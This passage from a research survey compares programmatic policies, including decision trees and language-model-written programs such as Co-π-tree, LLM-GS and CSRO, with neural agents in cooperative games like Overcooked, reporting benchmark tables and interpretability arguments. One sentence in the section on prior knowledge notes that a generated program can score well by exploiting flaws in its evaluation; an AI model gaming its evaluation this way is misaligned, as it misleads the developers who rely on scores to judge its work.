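R′ = R − α · [1 if the next state is blocked, otherwise 0],

where α sets the size of the penalty. If the usual route round a counter is costly, the partner has to learn another way to deliver soup. In practice, Kang and colleagues use a penalty that grows as the partner gets closer to the blocked state, and they gradually stop blocking states that the task can't do without, such as picking up a plate. The main agent trains for the ordinary reward, partly with copies of itself and partly with these partners. In Counter Circuit, it averaged 168 points with strangers, but only 38 when it had trained without the blocked partners.

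Kang and colleagues compared their method, SBC, with six others. The table shows average scores when two agents trained separately by the same method play together.

| Method | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 32 | 41 | 187 | 10 |
| Fictitious Co-Play (2021) | 107 | 166 | 227 | 140 |
| MEP (2021) | 83 | 143 | 205 | 43 |
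| E3T (2023) | 38 | 98 | 165 | 105 |
| GAMMA (2024) | 74 | 142 | 182 | 129 |
| CEC (2025) | 52 | 175 | 219 | 81 |
| SBC (2026) | 168 | 316 | 256 | 160 |

Apart from SBC, the newer methods rarely beat Fictitious Co-Play, which came second in three of the four layouts. SBC's lead is large, but Kang and colleagues ran the comparison themselves and tuned their own method for each environment. They also tested it with 40 people, and SBC scored highest on all five standard layouts. It had the fewest collisions per delivery, and the participants rated it highest for smooth teamwork.

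Zhang and colleagues developed CECP, which combines varied partners with varied kitchens. It follows the steps of Fictitious Co-Play, but both the partners and the final agent train on thousands of generated layouts. The final agent also has to predict the next state of the kitchen, which depends partly on what the partner does. This encourages the network to keep track of its partner.

Zhang and colleagues recruited 73 people to play with CECP and five other neural agents in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. CECP scored significantly higher than the others, and people rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. It had never trained on either kitchen, while all the other agents except CEC had. This is a strong result for networks, but it required a lot of computation. Each agent trained for 3 billion steps, and each of the two stages took about a day on a cluster of high-end processors,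 compared with six minutes for a KnowPC program.

Neither study compared its method with the other's or with a program. *Distilling Task-Level Coordination Policies for Generalizable Multi-Agent Cooperation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses a large language model to generate examples of good teamwork, then trains smaller, faster agents on them to play without it. These agents performed about as well as agents trained by reinforcement learning (the trial-and-error training described above) and made fewer wrong or unnecessary moves.

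### Networks that keep track of their partners

KnowPC's language has no memory and no conditions about the other chef. A recurrent network updates its memory at every step, so it can adjust to a partner during the game. Mon-Williams and colleagues asked whether such a network would learn to represent its partner's abilities if it was trained only to deliver soup.

They divided the work into preparing ingredients and serving soup, and let the agent choose which task its partner did. The partners differed in how many steps they had to wait between actions on each task. During training, the waits were 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 steps. In the test they were 0, 2, 3, 8 or 10, which produced combinations the agent had never encountered. The agent couldn't see the waits and had to infer them from the game.

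The three comparison agents were one with no memory, one trained with a single partner, and one trained with the full range of partners but unable to assign them tasks. The main agent earned more than the first two and was also better at giving partners the task they were faster at.

Mon-Williams and colleagues used linear probes to find out what the networks had stored. A linear probe is a simple classifier, which here predicted the partner's speed from a weighted sum of the values in the network's memory. At the start of a game the probes did no better than chance, but they improved as the agent spent more time with its partner. They worked best on the main agent and worst on the agent that couldn't assign tasks, even though both had trained with the same range of partners. This suggests that a network learns more about its partner when it can use the information.

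In another experiment, the partner changed halfway through the game from one faster at preparing ingredients to one faster at serving. Soup production recovered after the change, and the agent reassigned the new partner to serving. Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained "blind" agents that could sense only their own square and what they were carrying. With new partners of varying competence, these agents averaged 9.43 soups per game, compared with 5.8 for a similar agent trained with a single partner and 1.08 for an agent without memory.

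These findings show that a network can adapt to a partner's abilities without anyone designing a component for this. But all the partners were simulated, and in the main experiments they did whatever task the agent gave them, which a person might not. The partners also differed from one another in speed rather than in conventions such as which way to walk.

CECP adapts to its partner in an ordinary game, where it can't give orders. In one situation in Coordination Ring, it usually put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled. With a less skilled partner, it more often carried the onion to the other pot, where it would complete a soup. A program could do the same if its language included memory and a measure of the partner's skill, but someone would have to think of adding them.

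### Predictable behaviour without readable code

Advocates of programs argue that people cooperate better with an agent they can understand. A defender of networks can reply that a partner only needs to predict what the agent will do. People cooperate all the time without seeing how the other person makes decisions.

In *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022) found a way to make a network's behaviour more natural to people. They designed a game in which two players can see each other's cards, each with a number and a letter. Only the hinter knows which of the guesser's cards is the target. The hinter shows the guesser one of their own cards as a clue.

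Suppose the guesser holds 1B and 2A, and the hinter holds 1B and 3C. If the target were 1B, the hinter would show the matching 1B. A hint of 3C therefore suggests 2A, even though the two cards have nothing in common. People find this inference fairly intuitive, but ordinary networks trained by self-play developed private codes. They guessed correctly 85% of the time with their training partner and 27% of the time, no better than chance, with a partner they had not trained with.

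A standard network takes the cards as input and has one output for each possible move, so nothing in its design connects the move "show 3C" with the card 3C. Ma and colleagues also gave the network a description of each move, written with the same numbers and letters as the cards. An attention mechanism, which calculates how strongly different inputs relate to each other, then compared each move with the cards.

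These networks learned either to match similar cards or to match cards that were as different as possible. Agents that matched similar cards were right 77% of the time when paired with separately trained agents that used the same strategy. Ma and colleagues also had this kind of agent guess from hints given by ten university students. It was right 77% of the time, while the students were right 75% of the time with the same hints. The agent chose the same card as the students in 80.7% of games, while an ordinary network did so in 40.7%.

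So people can coordinate with a network they have never read. However, Ma and colleagues had to choose the agents with the more natural strategy, because training alone could just as easily have produced the opposite strategy. They also supplied the shared features by hand, much as Gu and colleagues did with KnowPC's vocabulary.

Hu and Sadigh took a more direct approach and told the network which convention to learn. They tested it in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see each other's cards but not their own, and have to give hints about colour or rank. One instruction told the agent to treat a colour hint as a sign to play the card, and another used rank hints in the same way. A language model judged whether each possible move fitted the instruction, and the agent then learned to choose the move with the highest value of

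Q(τ, a) + λ · log p(a | τ, instruction).

Q is the expected score after move a, given the game history τ. The language model provides the probability p, and λ controls how much the instruction matters. The language model alone can't play Hanabi well, but it can steer training towards one of several equally good conventions.

Ten people each played three games: one with an ordinary agent, one with an instructed agent whose instruction they hadn't seen, and one with an instructed agent whose instruction they had seen. A team scores 0 if it makes three wrong plays, and the maximum score is 25.

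| Agent | Average score | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 9.8 | 5 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, instruction hidden | 7.8 | 6 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, instruction shown | 18.7 | 1 of 10 |

Almost all the benefit came from avoiding lost games. Without those games, the averages are 19.6, 19.5 and 20.8. People who had seen the instruction also found the instructed agents easier to understand, more predictable and more trustworthy, although the agents' policies were the same.

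The experiment had only ten players, so the exact scores are uncertain. It still supports the claim that people play better when they understand their partner, since a sensible convention was no help until people knew about it. But the players needed only a few sentences describing the convention, not the full policy. A network can come with a description like this too, provided its behaviour matches it. Hu and Sadigh checked this in Hanabi by counting how the agents responded to each type of hint in 1,000 games.

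### Explaining a network after training

Researchers can also try to explain a network after training it, as Mon-Williams and colleagues did with linear probes. Zhang and colleagues used similar probes to estimate from CECP's memory whether its partner was at an early, middle or late stage of training. In games with people, the players whom the probes classed as most skilled also reported the most experience with Overcooked, on average. But the match was loose, and Zhang and colleagues note that the memory seems to capture a partner's general skill rather than their specific intentions.

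The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to relying on explanations of this kind. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that an explanation can't be completely faithful to the original model, because if it were, one could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with a model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and users may not know when. In a 400-step game of Overcooked, that would mean 40 steps on which the agent did something the explanation didn't predict.

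Rudin recommends models that are interpretable from the start, and disputes the common belief that this must make them less accurate. Her main examples come from areas such as criminal justice and medicine, where a model makes a single judgement from a list of meaningful facts. It is less clear that her view of accuracy applies to cooperative games, where an agent makes hundreds of linked decisions. In Paleja and colleagues' study of cooperative play, people scored better with neural agents than with trees.

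Her concern about faithfulness does apply to probes, but in a different form. A probe can show that a network's memory contains information, but not that the network uses it. Mon-Williams and colleagues trained one agent with a single partner, so it did not need to learn to tell partners apart. Probes could still partly predict a new partner's speed from the agent's memory. Perhaps a slow partner leaves the kitchen in a different state, and the memory reflects that.

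The evidence for the main agent is stronger because its decisions also matched its partners' abilities. A more direct test would be to alter the memory and see whether the agent's decisions change. Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest similar future work, in which the agent would start a game with the memory from an earlier game.

A program's text is the policy itself, so it can't be unfaithful in Rudin's sense, although people can still misread it. Developers could get the same guarantee from a network by training a decision tree to imitate it and using the tree as the policy instead. The tree would describe the agent's decisions exactly, but it might play worse than the network.

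## The case for programs written by language models

KnowPC has to work out sensible rules before its search begins. Some researchers now get such rules from a large language model instead. The model was trained on text about cooking and games and on a great deal of code, so it can draft a plausible program from a description of the task. Supporters argue that this weakens the trade-off between how readable a policy is and how well it plays.

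A language model can also control an agent directly. ProAgent and CausalPlan, two methods for Overcooked, prompt a model with a description of the kitchen during the game and use its answer to decide what the agent does next. The partner has to wait for each answer. If the model writes a program beforehand, ordinary code makes the decisions during play. Lin and colleagues list several earlier uses of this second approach, including Code as Policies (2023), in which a language model writes Python programs for robots.

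### One tree to predict and one to act

Zhang and colleagues' policy tree for Overcooked comes from a method of this kind called Co-π-tree, which they published in June 2026. The policy has two parts:

ẑₜ = T_pred(xₜ)  and  aₜ = T_act(xₜ, ẑₜ).

Here xₜ describes the kitchen at step t, including what each chef is holding, how many onions each pot contains, whether a soup is ready and what each chef did last. From this description, the prediction tree, T_pred, produces ẑₜ, a guess at the partner's current errand. The action tree, T_act, uses the description and the guess to choose the agent's own errand, aₜ. Both trees use the same six errands, called macro-actions: picking up an onion, putting it in a pot, picking up a dish, filling it with soup, delivering the soup and putting something on a counter. A routine called the executor carries out the chosen errand.

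Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, to write and revise the trees over ten rounds. Each round has five steps:

1. GPT-4o writes a prediction tree as a list of if-then statements, then an action tree to go with it.
2. It translates both trees into a Python program.
3. The executor runs the program with a practice partner and records each scene, whether the chosen action was possible, and whether the prediction was right.
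4. If the program scores at least as well as the best one so far, it becomes the new best. Otherwise the method goes back to the old one.
5. GPT-4o reads the record of the best program's play and names one branch that wastes time. It describes what the branch does now and what it should do instead, and the next round starts from this advice.

The advice takes the place of a gradient. Each decision comes from a particular branch of the tree, so the model can trace a repeated delay to the branch responsible. It may still pick the wrong branch, but the method discards the resulting change if the score falls.

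In one example from Cramped Room, with a human proxy as the practice partner, the first tree averaged 160 points. It sent the chef to fetch a dish as soon as any soup was ready, even if a pot still needed onions. GPT-4o identified this branch as a problem and changed it to put onions first. Later revisions changed what the chef did with a dish when no soup was ready, and corrected a prediction about partners with empty hands. The best tree averaged 186.7 points.

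The refined tree also avoids the wasted trip that two KnowPC chefs make. If every pot is full and a soup is ready, a chef with empty hands normally fetches a dish. But if the tree last predicted that the partner was fetching or filling a dish, the chef gets an onion instead. A worked example in the prompt recommended fetching a second dish in almost the same situation, so the language model did not simply copy this rule from the prompt.

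### Scores with other agents

Zhang and colleagues tested Co-π-tree with partners trained by five neural methods and with a human proxy, excluding the partner it had practised with. The table shows each method's average scores as the first chef and as the second chef. The overall averages use the unrounded scores.

| Method | Cramped Room | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit | Asymmetric Advantages | Forced Coordination | Overall |
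|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 131 / 130 | 96 / 96 | 48 / 40 | 150 / 83 | 40 / 21 | 84 |
| Self-play | 155 / 158 | 104 / 128 | 30 / 36 | 151 / 190 | 13 / 29 | 99 |
| Population-based training | 161 / 159 | 119 / 128 | 44 / 35 | 148 / 136 | 21 / 61 | 101 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 176 / 170 | 136 / 138 | 43 / 38 | 141 / 170 | 56 / 19 | 109 |
| MEP | 161 / 169 | 152 / 140 | 54 / 65 | 116 / 178 | 24 / 35 | 109 |
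| COLE | 154 / 154 | 150 / 144 | 85 / 86 | 188 / 150 | 40 / 41 | 119 |
| ProAgent | 171 / 168 | 151 / 143 | 108 / 106 | 257 / 228 | 57 / 33 | 142 |
| CausalPlan | 175 / 170 | 156 / 152 | 109 / 105 | 250 / 229 | 64 / 35 | 144 |
| Co-π-tree | 182 / 180 | 166 / 162 | 118 / 116 | 275 / 239 | 63 / 36 | 154 |

Co-π-tree scored highest in eight of the ten cases. Zhang and colleagues emphasize that it beat the average of the other methods by 35.4%, but that average includes weak methods such as self-play and the human proxy. It beat CausalPlan, the second-best method, by only 6.4%, and it beat COLE, the best method without a language model, by 28.9%. The comparison leaves out newer neural methods such as E3T and SBC, so it doesn't show that the tree would beat the best networks available in 2026.

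Co-π-tree's advantage over ProAgent and CausalPlan is clearer in speed than in points. It made 77.7% fewer language model queries than the average of those two methods, and took 97.1% less time per decision during play. The query count includes the queries used to write the tree. A finished tree needs no more, so the saving grows with every game. For a partner who has to react within seconds, the shorter delay probably matters more than the extra points.

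### What the revisions and predictions add

Zhang and colleagues also tested versions of Co-π-tree with parts removed. These are their average scores across all ten cases, calculated from the results for each layout.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 153.6 |
| Action tree does not use the prediction | 155.0 |
| No prediction tree | 145.1 |
| No revisions after the first draft | 142.1 |

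The first draft scored about as well as ProAgent and well above every neural method in the comparison. This result is the best evidence that a language model can supply what KnowPC's search lacked when it ran without its reasoner. Ten rounds of revision then raised the average score by about 8%.

The prediction tree helped even when the action tree ignored its output. Zhang and colleagues compare this to chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model works through intermediate steps before it answers. Writing down what a partner might do seems to have helped GPT-4o write better actions. Using the prediction during the game did not improve the average score further, and they suggest that the prediction may be unreliable when a partner's behaviour is hard to interpret.

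Revision did not help in Forced Coordination, where neither chef can serve a soup alone. The first draft averaged 67 and 36 points from the two positions, and the revised tree averaged 63 and 36. Zhang and colleagues explain that the tree can adapt too closely to its practice partner's habits, such as when to leave an onion or a dish on the counter. With a partner who has different habits, the tree still chooses legal actions, but they don't fit with what the partner does. Self-play agents have the same problem when they develop private conventions, and writing the policy as code does not remove it. The obvious remedy is to revise the tree with several partners at once, as Fictitious Co-Play does when training networks.

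### Games with people

Zhang and colleagues recruited 20 volunteers aged 18 to 30, nearly all new to Overcooked. After receiving instructions and playing at least five practice rounds, the volunteers played two games with each agent, one from each starting position. The order of the agents was random, so the volunteers did not know which would come next.

The full method had the highest average score on all five layouts. The version whose action tree ignored the prediction came next, followed by the version with no prediction tree. Zhang and colleagues report that most of the differences were statistically significant. So using the prediction during play seems to have helped with human partners, though it had not helped with AI partners. People may be easier to predict than networks, at least for rules that a language model wrote.

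The reported comparison is between the full tree and two other versions of it, so it doesn't show whether people play better with a tree than with a neural agent. Zhang and colleagues left out ProAgent because it was too slow for a live game. They also don't describe showing the tree to volunteers. The results are evidence that a generated program can be a good partner, but not that people benefit from being able to read it.

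### Using a draft to start a search

If a language model's draft is already close to a good program, a conventional search can find the remaining changes. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this with their LLM-GS method in *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search*. Their tasks involve a single simulated robot, Karel, so the results concern the search for programs rather than cooperation.

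Karel moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. Its DSL has five actions, such as "move" and "turn left", and five conditions, such as "the way ahead is clear". Language models are trained on little code in this DSL, so Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write each program in Python first and then translate it. On a task called Snake, only 30% of the programs GPT-4 wrote directly in the DSL would run, compared with 99% when it started from Python.

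LLM-GS then improves the best drafts by hill climbing. It makes many copies of a program, replaces a random part of each copy, and moves to a copy that scores higher. The number of copies, k, grows during the search:

log₂ k = (1 − r) · log₂ 32 + r · log₂ 2048,

where r rises from 0 to 1. The search tries 32 copies at a time at first, 256 when r is one half, and 2,048 at the end. It therefore stays cheap if the draft needs only a small repair, but can look further afield if the small repairs fail.

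The benefit was largest on DoorKey, where Karel must find a key in one room and then put a marker on a goal in another. Finding the key earns half the reward, and most of the older search methods got stuck at that point. None of them had solved the task after trying a million programs, while LLM-GS solved it after about 500,000. GPT-4's drafts already had a stage for each room but steered Karel badly, and the search fixed the steering. By the end of the search, LLM-GS had significantly outperformed ordinary hill climbing on eight of the ten tasks.

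Half a million programs is still a lot, especially as Liu and colleagues ran each one on 32 versions of the task. They also asked GPT-4 to revise its own DoorKey programs without any search. The programs stopped improving after about two rounds, even when GPT-4 received a step-by-step record of what had gone wrong. Co-π-tree gained more from revision, perhaps because its executor handles navigation and GPT-4o only had to choose subtasks, whereas GPT-4 had to get every turn right in Karel.

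### Writing a response to a set of players

Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, presented at the multi-agent conference AAMAS, use a language model to write programs for competitive games. Their method, CSRO, keeps a growing set of programs. In each round it works out a mixture σ of these programs that is hard to beat, then asks the model for a best response, meaning a policy that does as well as possible against the mixture:

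π* = argmax E [ u(π, π′) ],  with π′ drawn from σ.

Here u(π, π′) is the score of policy π against opponent π′. The older version of this method trains a neural network to find π*. In CSRO, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro writes π* as a Python program after reading the opponents' code or a summary of it. CSRO then adds the new program to the set and repeats the process for 20 rounds.

In one test, Hennes and colleagues had their programs play 1,000-round matches of Rock-Paper-Scissors against 43 hand-written entries from past programming competitions. A player who moves at random can't lose on average, but a good player can win more by spotting patterns in an opponent's moves. The "balance" column in the table gives the average score minus the loss to the most damaging opponent.

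| Method | Average score | Worst loss | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSRO, with opponents' code and revisions | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
| CSRO, with opponent summaries and no revisions | 130.2 | 66.7 | 63.5 |
| CSRO, with no information about opponents | 135.3 | 614.2 | −478.9 |
| Neural network trained to find best responses | −108.9 | 423.2 | −532.1 |
| Language model (27 billion parameters) queried every round | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 |
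| Contextual regret minimisation, trained by self-play | 164.8 | 16.3 | 148.5 |

The generated programs easily beat the neural network. They almost matched a language model that needed 1,000 queries per match, but a self-play method without a language model did better than both. In a small poker game, the best version of CSRO had a balance of 44.9, compared with 39.8 for a near-optimal equilibrium strategy and −45.0 for the neural network.

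Both games are zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Hennes and colleagues say the method carries over to other kinds of games, but they did not test it on cooperative ones. In principle, a language model could write a program that is a best response to a set of partners, much as Fictitious Co-Play trains a network with a pool of them. The partners would need to follow different conventions, and a search for hard-to-beat opponents does not select for that variety.

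### Feedback beyond the score

A language model can use information that a single score leaves out. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) tested how much this helps in two social dilemmas, games in which selfish behaviour makes the group worse off. In Cleanup, ten agents earn a point for each apple they pick, but apples grow only while a nearby river is clean, and agents lose a point for cleaning it. In Gathering, the agents share apples that grow back, and they can temporarily knock one another out of the game.

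Gallego asked two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to write a program and revise it three times. In one condition, the model saw only its previous code and the average reward per agent. In the other, it also saw measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. Equality is

E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N · Σᵢ Rᵢ),

where Rᵢ is the total reward of agent i and N is the number of agents. It equals 1 when everyone earns the same. Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect rewards, so it is low if the apples run out early. In both conditions, the prompt told the model to maximise the average reward.

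The table shows the total reward per time step, with the range across runs in brackets.

| Game and model | Reward only | Reward and social measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering, Claude | 3.47 (3.39 to 3.56) | 3.53 (1.60 to 4.58) |
| Gathering, Gemini | 4.58 (4.48 to 4.63) | 4.59 (4.50 to 4.65) |
| Cleanup, Claude | 1.14 (1.04 to 1.32) | 1.37 (1.16 to 1.73) |
| Cleanup, Gemini | 1.79 (1.16 to 2.57) | 2.75 (1.44 to 3.49) |

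The extra measures made little difference in Gathering but raised Gemini's average in Cleanup by 54%. Gallego explains this with what he calls feedback aliasing, where different faults produce the same score. Suppose the reward in Cleanup were the number of cleaners times the number of pickers. Three cleaners and seven pickers would earn 21 points, and so would seven cleaners and three pickers. The best split, five of each, would earn 25, but a score of 21 could mean there are too few cleaners or too many. The other measures distinguish these cases, because too few cleaners lower sustainability and too many lower equality. With this feedback, the models wrote programs that sent more agents to clean when the river was dirtier, whereas with the reward alone they gave agents fixed roles.

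The explanation is plausible, but Gallego ran each condition only three times, and the ranges overlap in Cleanup. All ten agents could also see the whole game, and they ran the same program, so no agent had to work with one running a different program. For comparison, he used a simple table-based learning method, not a neural network. His results are therefore better evidence for giving code-writing models richer feedback than for choosing programs over neural networks.

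### How much people still supply

Critics can object that people still do much of the work. Zhang and colleagues wrote the kitchen description, the six macro-actions and the executor by hand, and list the actions and executor as a limitation. Their prompt also gives GPT-4o the preconditions of each action, such as having empty hands before picking up an onion, which KnowPC's reasoner had to learn from recorded play. The prompt includes strategy advice too, such as preparing the next soup while a pot still has room. The first draft's score of 142 therefore reflects the prompt and the executor as well as GPT-4o's own knowledge. The ablations don't separate these contributions, because every version used the same executor.

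Liu and colleagues acknowledge that LLM-GS needs an expert to design a DSL and explain it to the model, but point out that the expert has to do this only once for each kind of environment. When they invented two new Karel tasks and changed only the task description in the prompt, LLM-GS still found better programs than hill climbing, and found them sooner. Someone who can't program could write such a description, whereas a neural network usually has to be retrained when its reward changes.

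Overcooked-AI has been a public benchmark since 2019, so GPT-4o may also have learned about the game from code and papers in its training data. Zhang and colleagues do not report a test for this. Hennes and colleagues accept that Gemini was probably trained on strategies for Rock-Paper-Scissors, but argue that it still had to respond to a new mixture of opponents. Their results partly support this argument. Without information about its opponents, the method scored about as well on average as the version given summaries, but lost far more heavily to its worst opponent. General knowledge was enough to beat weak players, but the programs became robust only when the model had information about its opponents.

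In *Language Models Speed Up Local Search for Finding Programmatic Policies*, Sadmine, Baier and Lelis (2024) tested the role of prior knowledge more directly. They used GPT-3.5 to draft programs for three competitive games, then improved the drafts with local search. When they replaced the function names in the DSL with meaningless ones, performance dropped sharply, even though the functions did the same things. Much of the model's advantage came from names such as "harvest", which hint at when to use a function.

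What a language model has learned from human writing can be useful when it writes programs for agents. A household robot, for example, will mostly do things that people have written about, in places full of objects with familiar names. But success in a famous cooking game is weak evidence that a model can write good programs for unfamiliar tasks. A kitchen with invented ingredients and an unusual recipe would be a better test. Developers also have to check what a generated program does, because it can score well by exploiting flaws in its evaluation.

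### Programs that are hard to read

Language models can write long programs as easily as short ones, which threatens the main reason for using programs, their interpretability. Hennes and colleagues' best Rock-Paper-Scissors program combines 32 predictors, each based on a different assumption about how the opponent chooses. The program weights each predictor's vote on the next move in proportion to the fifth power of that predictor's recent score, so a predictor with twice the score of another gets 32 times the weight. The program also estimates how the opponent is predicting its moves and tries to counter those predictions.

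Hennes and colleagues call this program interpretable because its code has comments and its parts have clear purposes. A programmer could learn how it works, which would be much harder with a network. But no one could work through 32 predictions and a weighted vote in their head during a match, so the program fails Lipton's test of simulatability. Developers can limit a program's length, and Zhang and colleagues cap each of GPT-4o's answers at 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words.

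Even a short tree can mislead a reader. In the refined tree for Cramped Room, the first rule for a chef with empty hands covers every situation. If the program follows the first rule that fits, it will never use the nine other rules for empty hands that come after it, which include all those that refer to the partner's current errand. A reader who sees those rules might conclude that the chef responds closely to its partner, when the partner's behaviour affects its choice in only one situation.

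The same tree contains an impossible instruction. If the chef is holding a dish and every pot is idle, it is told to pick up an onion, which it can't do with its hands full. Zhang and colleagues' prompt for revisions includes this exact mistake as an example of what to avoid. The chef may not get stuck, because another prompt allows GPT-4o to add code that replaces illegal actions when it translates the tree into Python. But the program would then do something that isn't in the tree, and anyone who wanted to know exactly how the agent behaves would have to read the code.

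## How hard are programs to optimise?

One recent way to optimise a program without a gradient is to ask a language model to write it. Older methods copy a neural network that has already learned the task, train a smooth version of the program and then make it discrete, or search through possible programs by trial and error. Depending on the method, the program may score lower, be harder to read or take longer to train. Researchers have tested most of these methods on single agents, and cooperation makes the problem harder because the agent's partner may be changing too.

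### Copying a trained network

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, trained programs to drive a simulated racing car. The program reads 29 sensors and sets the steering and acceleration. Their method, Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS), has five steps:

1. Train a neural network to drive, and record its sensor readings and actions over a lap.
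2. Find a program that acts much like the network on these recordings.
3. Drive a lap with the program. For each situation that comes up, work out what the network would have done, and add this to the recordings.
4. Try programs similar to the current one, and keep the one that is closest to the network on all the recordings.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the program's reward stops rising.

The distance between a program p and the network n is

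d(p, n) = Σₕ ‖p(h) − n(h)‖,

where h is a history of sensor readings and p(h) and n(h) are the actions that the program and the network choose. This distance is easier to work with than the reward. A lap's reward depends on every decision in the lap, so it gives little information about any one of them, whereas the network supplies a target for each decision.

Step 3 matters because a poor program gets into situations that the network avoids. For example, the program may steer towards a wall, and recordings of the network's own laps don't show how to recover from that.

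Verma and colleagues also narrowed the search with a "sketch", a template that leaves parts of the program blank. Their template uses if-conditions to switch between PID controllers, which are standard controllers that respond to the current error, its recent total and how fast it is changing. NDPS fills in the conditions and numbers. It chooses the numbers by Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of the results so far to decide which values to try next.

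The table shows the average lap times on two tracks. "None" means the method found no program that could finish the race within 12 hours.

| Version | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| NDPS | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| NDPS without if-conditions | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| Search without the network | 2:07.09 | None |
| NDPS without step 3 | None | None |
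| NDPS without the template | None | None |

The program took 13% longer per lap than the network on the easier track and 45% longer on the harder one. The search did far worse without a network to copy, and failed completely without the template. So the program depended on the template's human knowledge of how to control a car at least as much as on the network. On the easier track, a single controller without if-conditions was nearly as good as the full program.

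NDPS keeps the same neural network as the teacher throughout, even if no program can imitate it well. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced PROPEL, which lets the teacher change. PROPEL starts with a program, adds a neural part to it and improves the combination by gradient descent. It then looks for the program that best imitates the combination, and repeats the process from there. The imitation step is called a projection because it replaces the combination with the nearest allowed program.

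The projection can undo the gradient's progress. Suppose the language allows a steering strength of 1 or 2, and the program currently uses 1. If gradient training raises the strength to 1.3, the nearest allowed value is still 1, so the program doesn't change. Training has to raise the strength past 1.5 before the projection rounds it to 2. If training goes on for too long, though, the combination may come to rely on behaviour that no program in the language can reproduce.

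### What the copy loses

A small example shows how much a program can lose when the network's rule doesn't fit the DSL. Suppose an agent observes two numbers, x and y, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Action A earns x + y − 1 points, and action B earns nothing. The network learns the best rule, which is to choose A when x + y > 1. The DSL can compare only one number at a time with a threshold.

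The network earns an average of 1/6 of a point per decision. The best program with a single test is "if y is above 0.5, do A, else do B" (or the same rule with x), which earns 1/8. A program with three tests can do better by first checking whether x is above 0.5. If it is, the program chooses A when y is above 0.25; otherwise it chooses A when y is above 0.75. Dividing x into more bands brings the program's average closer to the network's.

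| Tests in the program | Decisions that differ from the network's | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| 7 | 6.3% | 1.6% |
| 15 | 3.1% | 0.4% |

The loss in points shrinks quickly because the remaining mistakes occur where A and B are worth nearly the same. But the program now needs 15 tests to approximate a rule that takes one line of arithmetic. If the language allowed "x + y is above 1" as a condition, a single test would express the rule exactly.

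Leaving a fact out of the DSL is worse than leaving out an operation. If the DSL had no way to refer to y, the program would lose 25% of the points however many rules it had. KnowPC's language has this kind of gap because it has no condition for the partner's position.

### Weighting the mistakes that matter

In that example, mistakes do little harm because they happen when the choice hardly matters. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) describes a task where a single mistake can lose the whole reward. An expert walks left along a corridor, then takes a turning that leads to a reward of T points. A policy that always goes left agrees with the expert everywhere except at the turning, and earns nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere, but reaches another reward that is worth nearly as much. Judging the copies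 by how often they match the expert would strongly favour the policy that earns nothing.

Their method, VIPER, copies a network into a decision tree but gives each state a weight:

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a).

V and Q are the same expected scores as in the policy gradient, assuming that the network makes every decision except a. The weight is therefore the expected score lost by taking the worst possible action in that state. Suppose a chef can expect 50 more points in each of two states. If the worst action would reduce this to 49 in the first state and 30 in the second, their weights are 1 and 20, and VIPER includes the second state 20 times as often in the tree's training data.

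Like NDPS, VIPER repeatedly lets the copy play and records what the network would have done. Each round, it grows a new tree with a standard algorithm, and at the end it keeps the best one. Bastani and colleagues tested it on the video game Pong, with the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as inputs. They compared it with DAgger, an earlier method that treats all mistakes as equally bad. The table shows the size of the smallest tree that reached each score, out of a maximum of 21.

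| Score | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

The best VIPER tree matched the network's perfect score, but it had 769 nodes, more than most people would want to read. Gaining the last point of that score made the tree six times as large. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, an even less readable tree of 9,757 nodes scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network.

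*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees don't have the best possible trade-off between size and score. Some of the extra nodes therefore come from how VIPER grows the trees, and better algorithms could remove them.

Copying also seems to be much easier than training a tree directly. On a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, VIPER found a three-node tree with the maximum score of 200. A method that learned a tree without a teacher had reached only 104 after 200,000 games, even though such a simple tree could solve the task. Bastani and colleagues included the games used to train VIPER's teacher network in VIPER's total.

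However, average scores can hide failures. In a simplified version of Pong, a 31-node tree played perfectly in 50 test games. Bastani and colleagues then used a program that checks every possible case and found a starting position near the edge of the screen where the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. The original network did not make this mistake. They fixed the tree by adding one rule at the top. A similar fix would be much harder to make in a network.

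### Training a smooth tree

Another approach is to give the program a gradient during training. A hard test such as "is x above c?" has an output of 0 or 1. A soft decision tree replaces it with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − c))).

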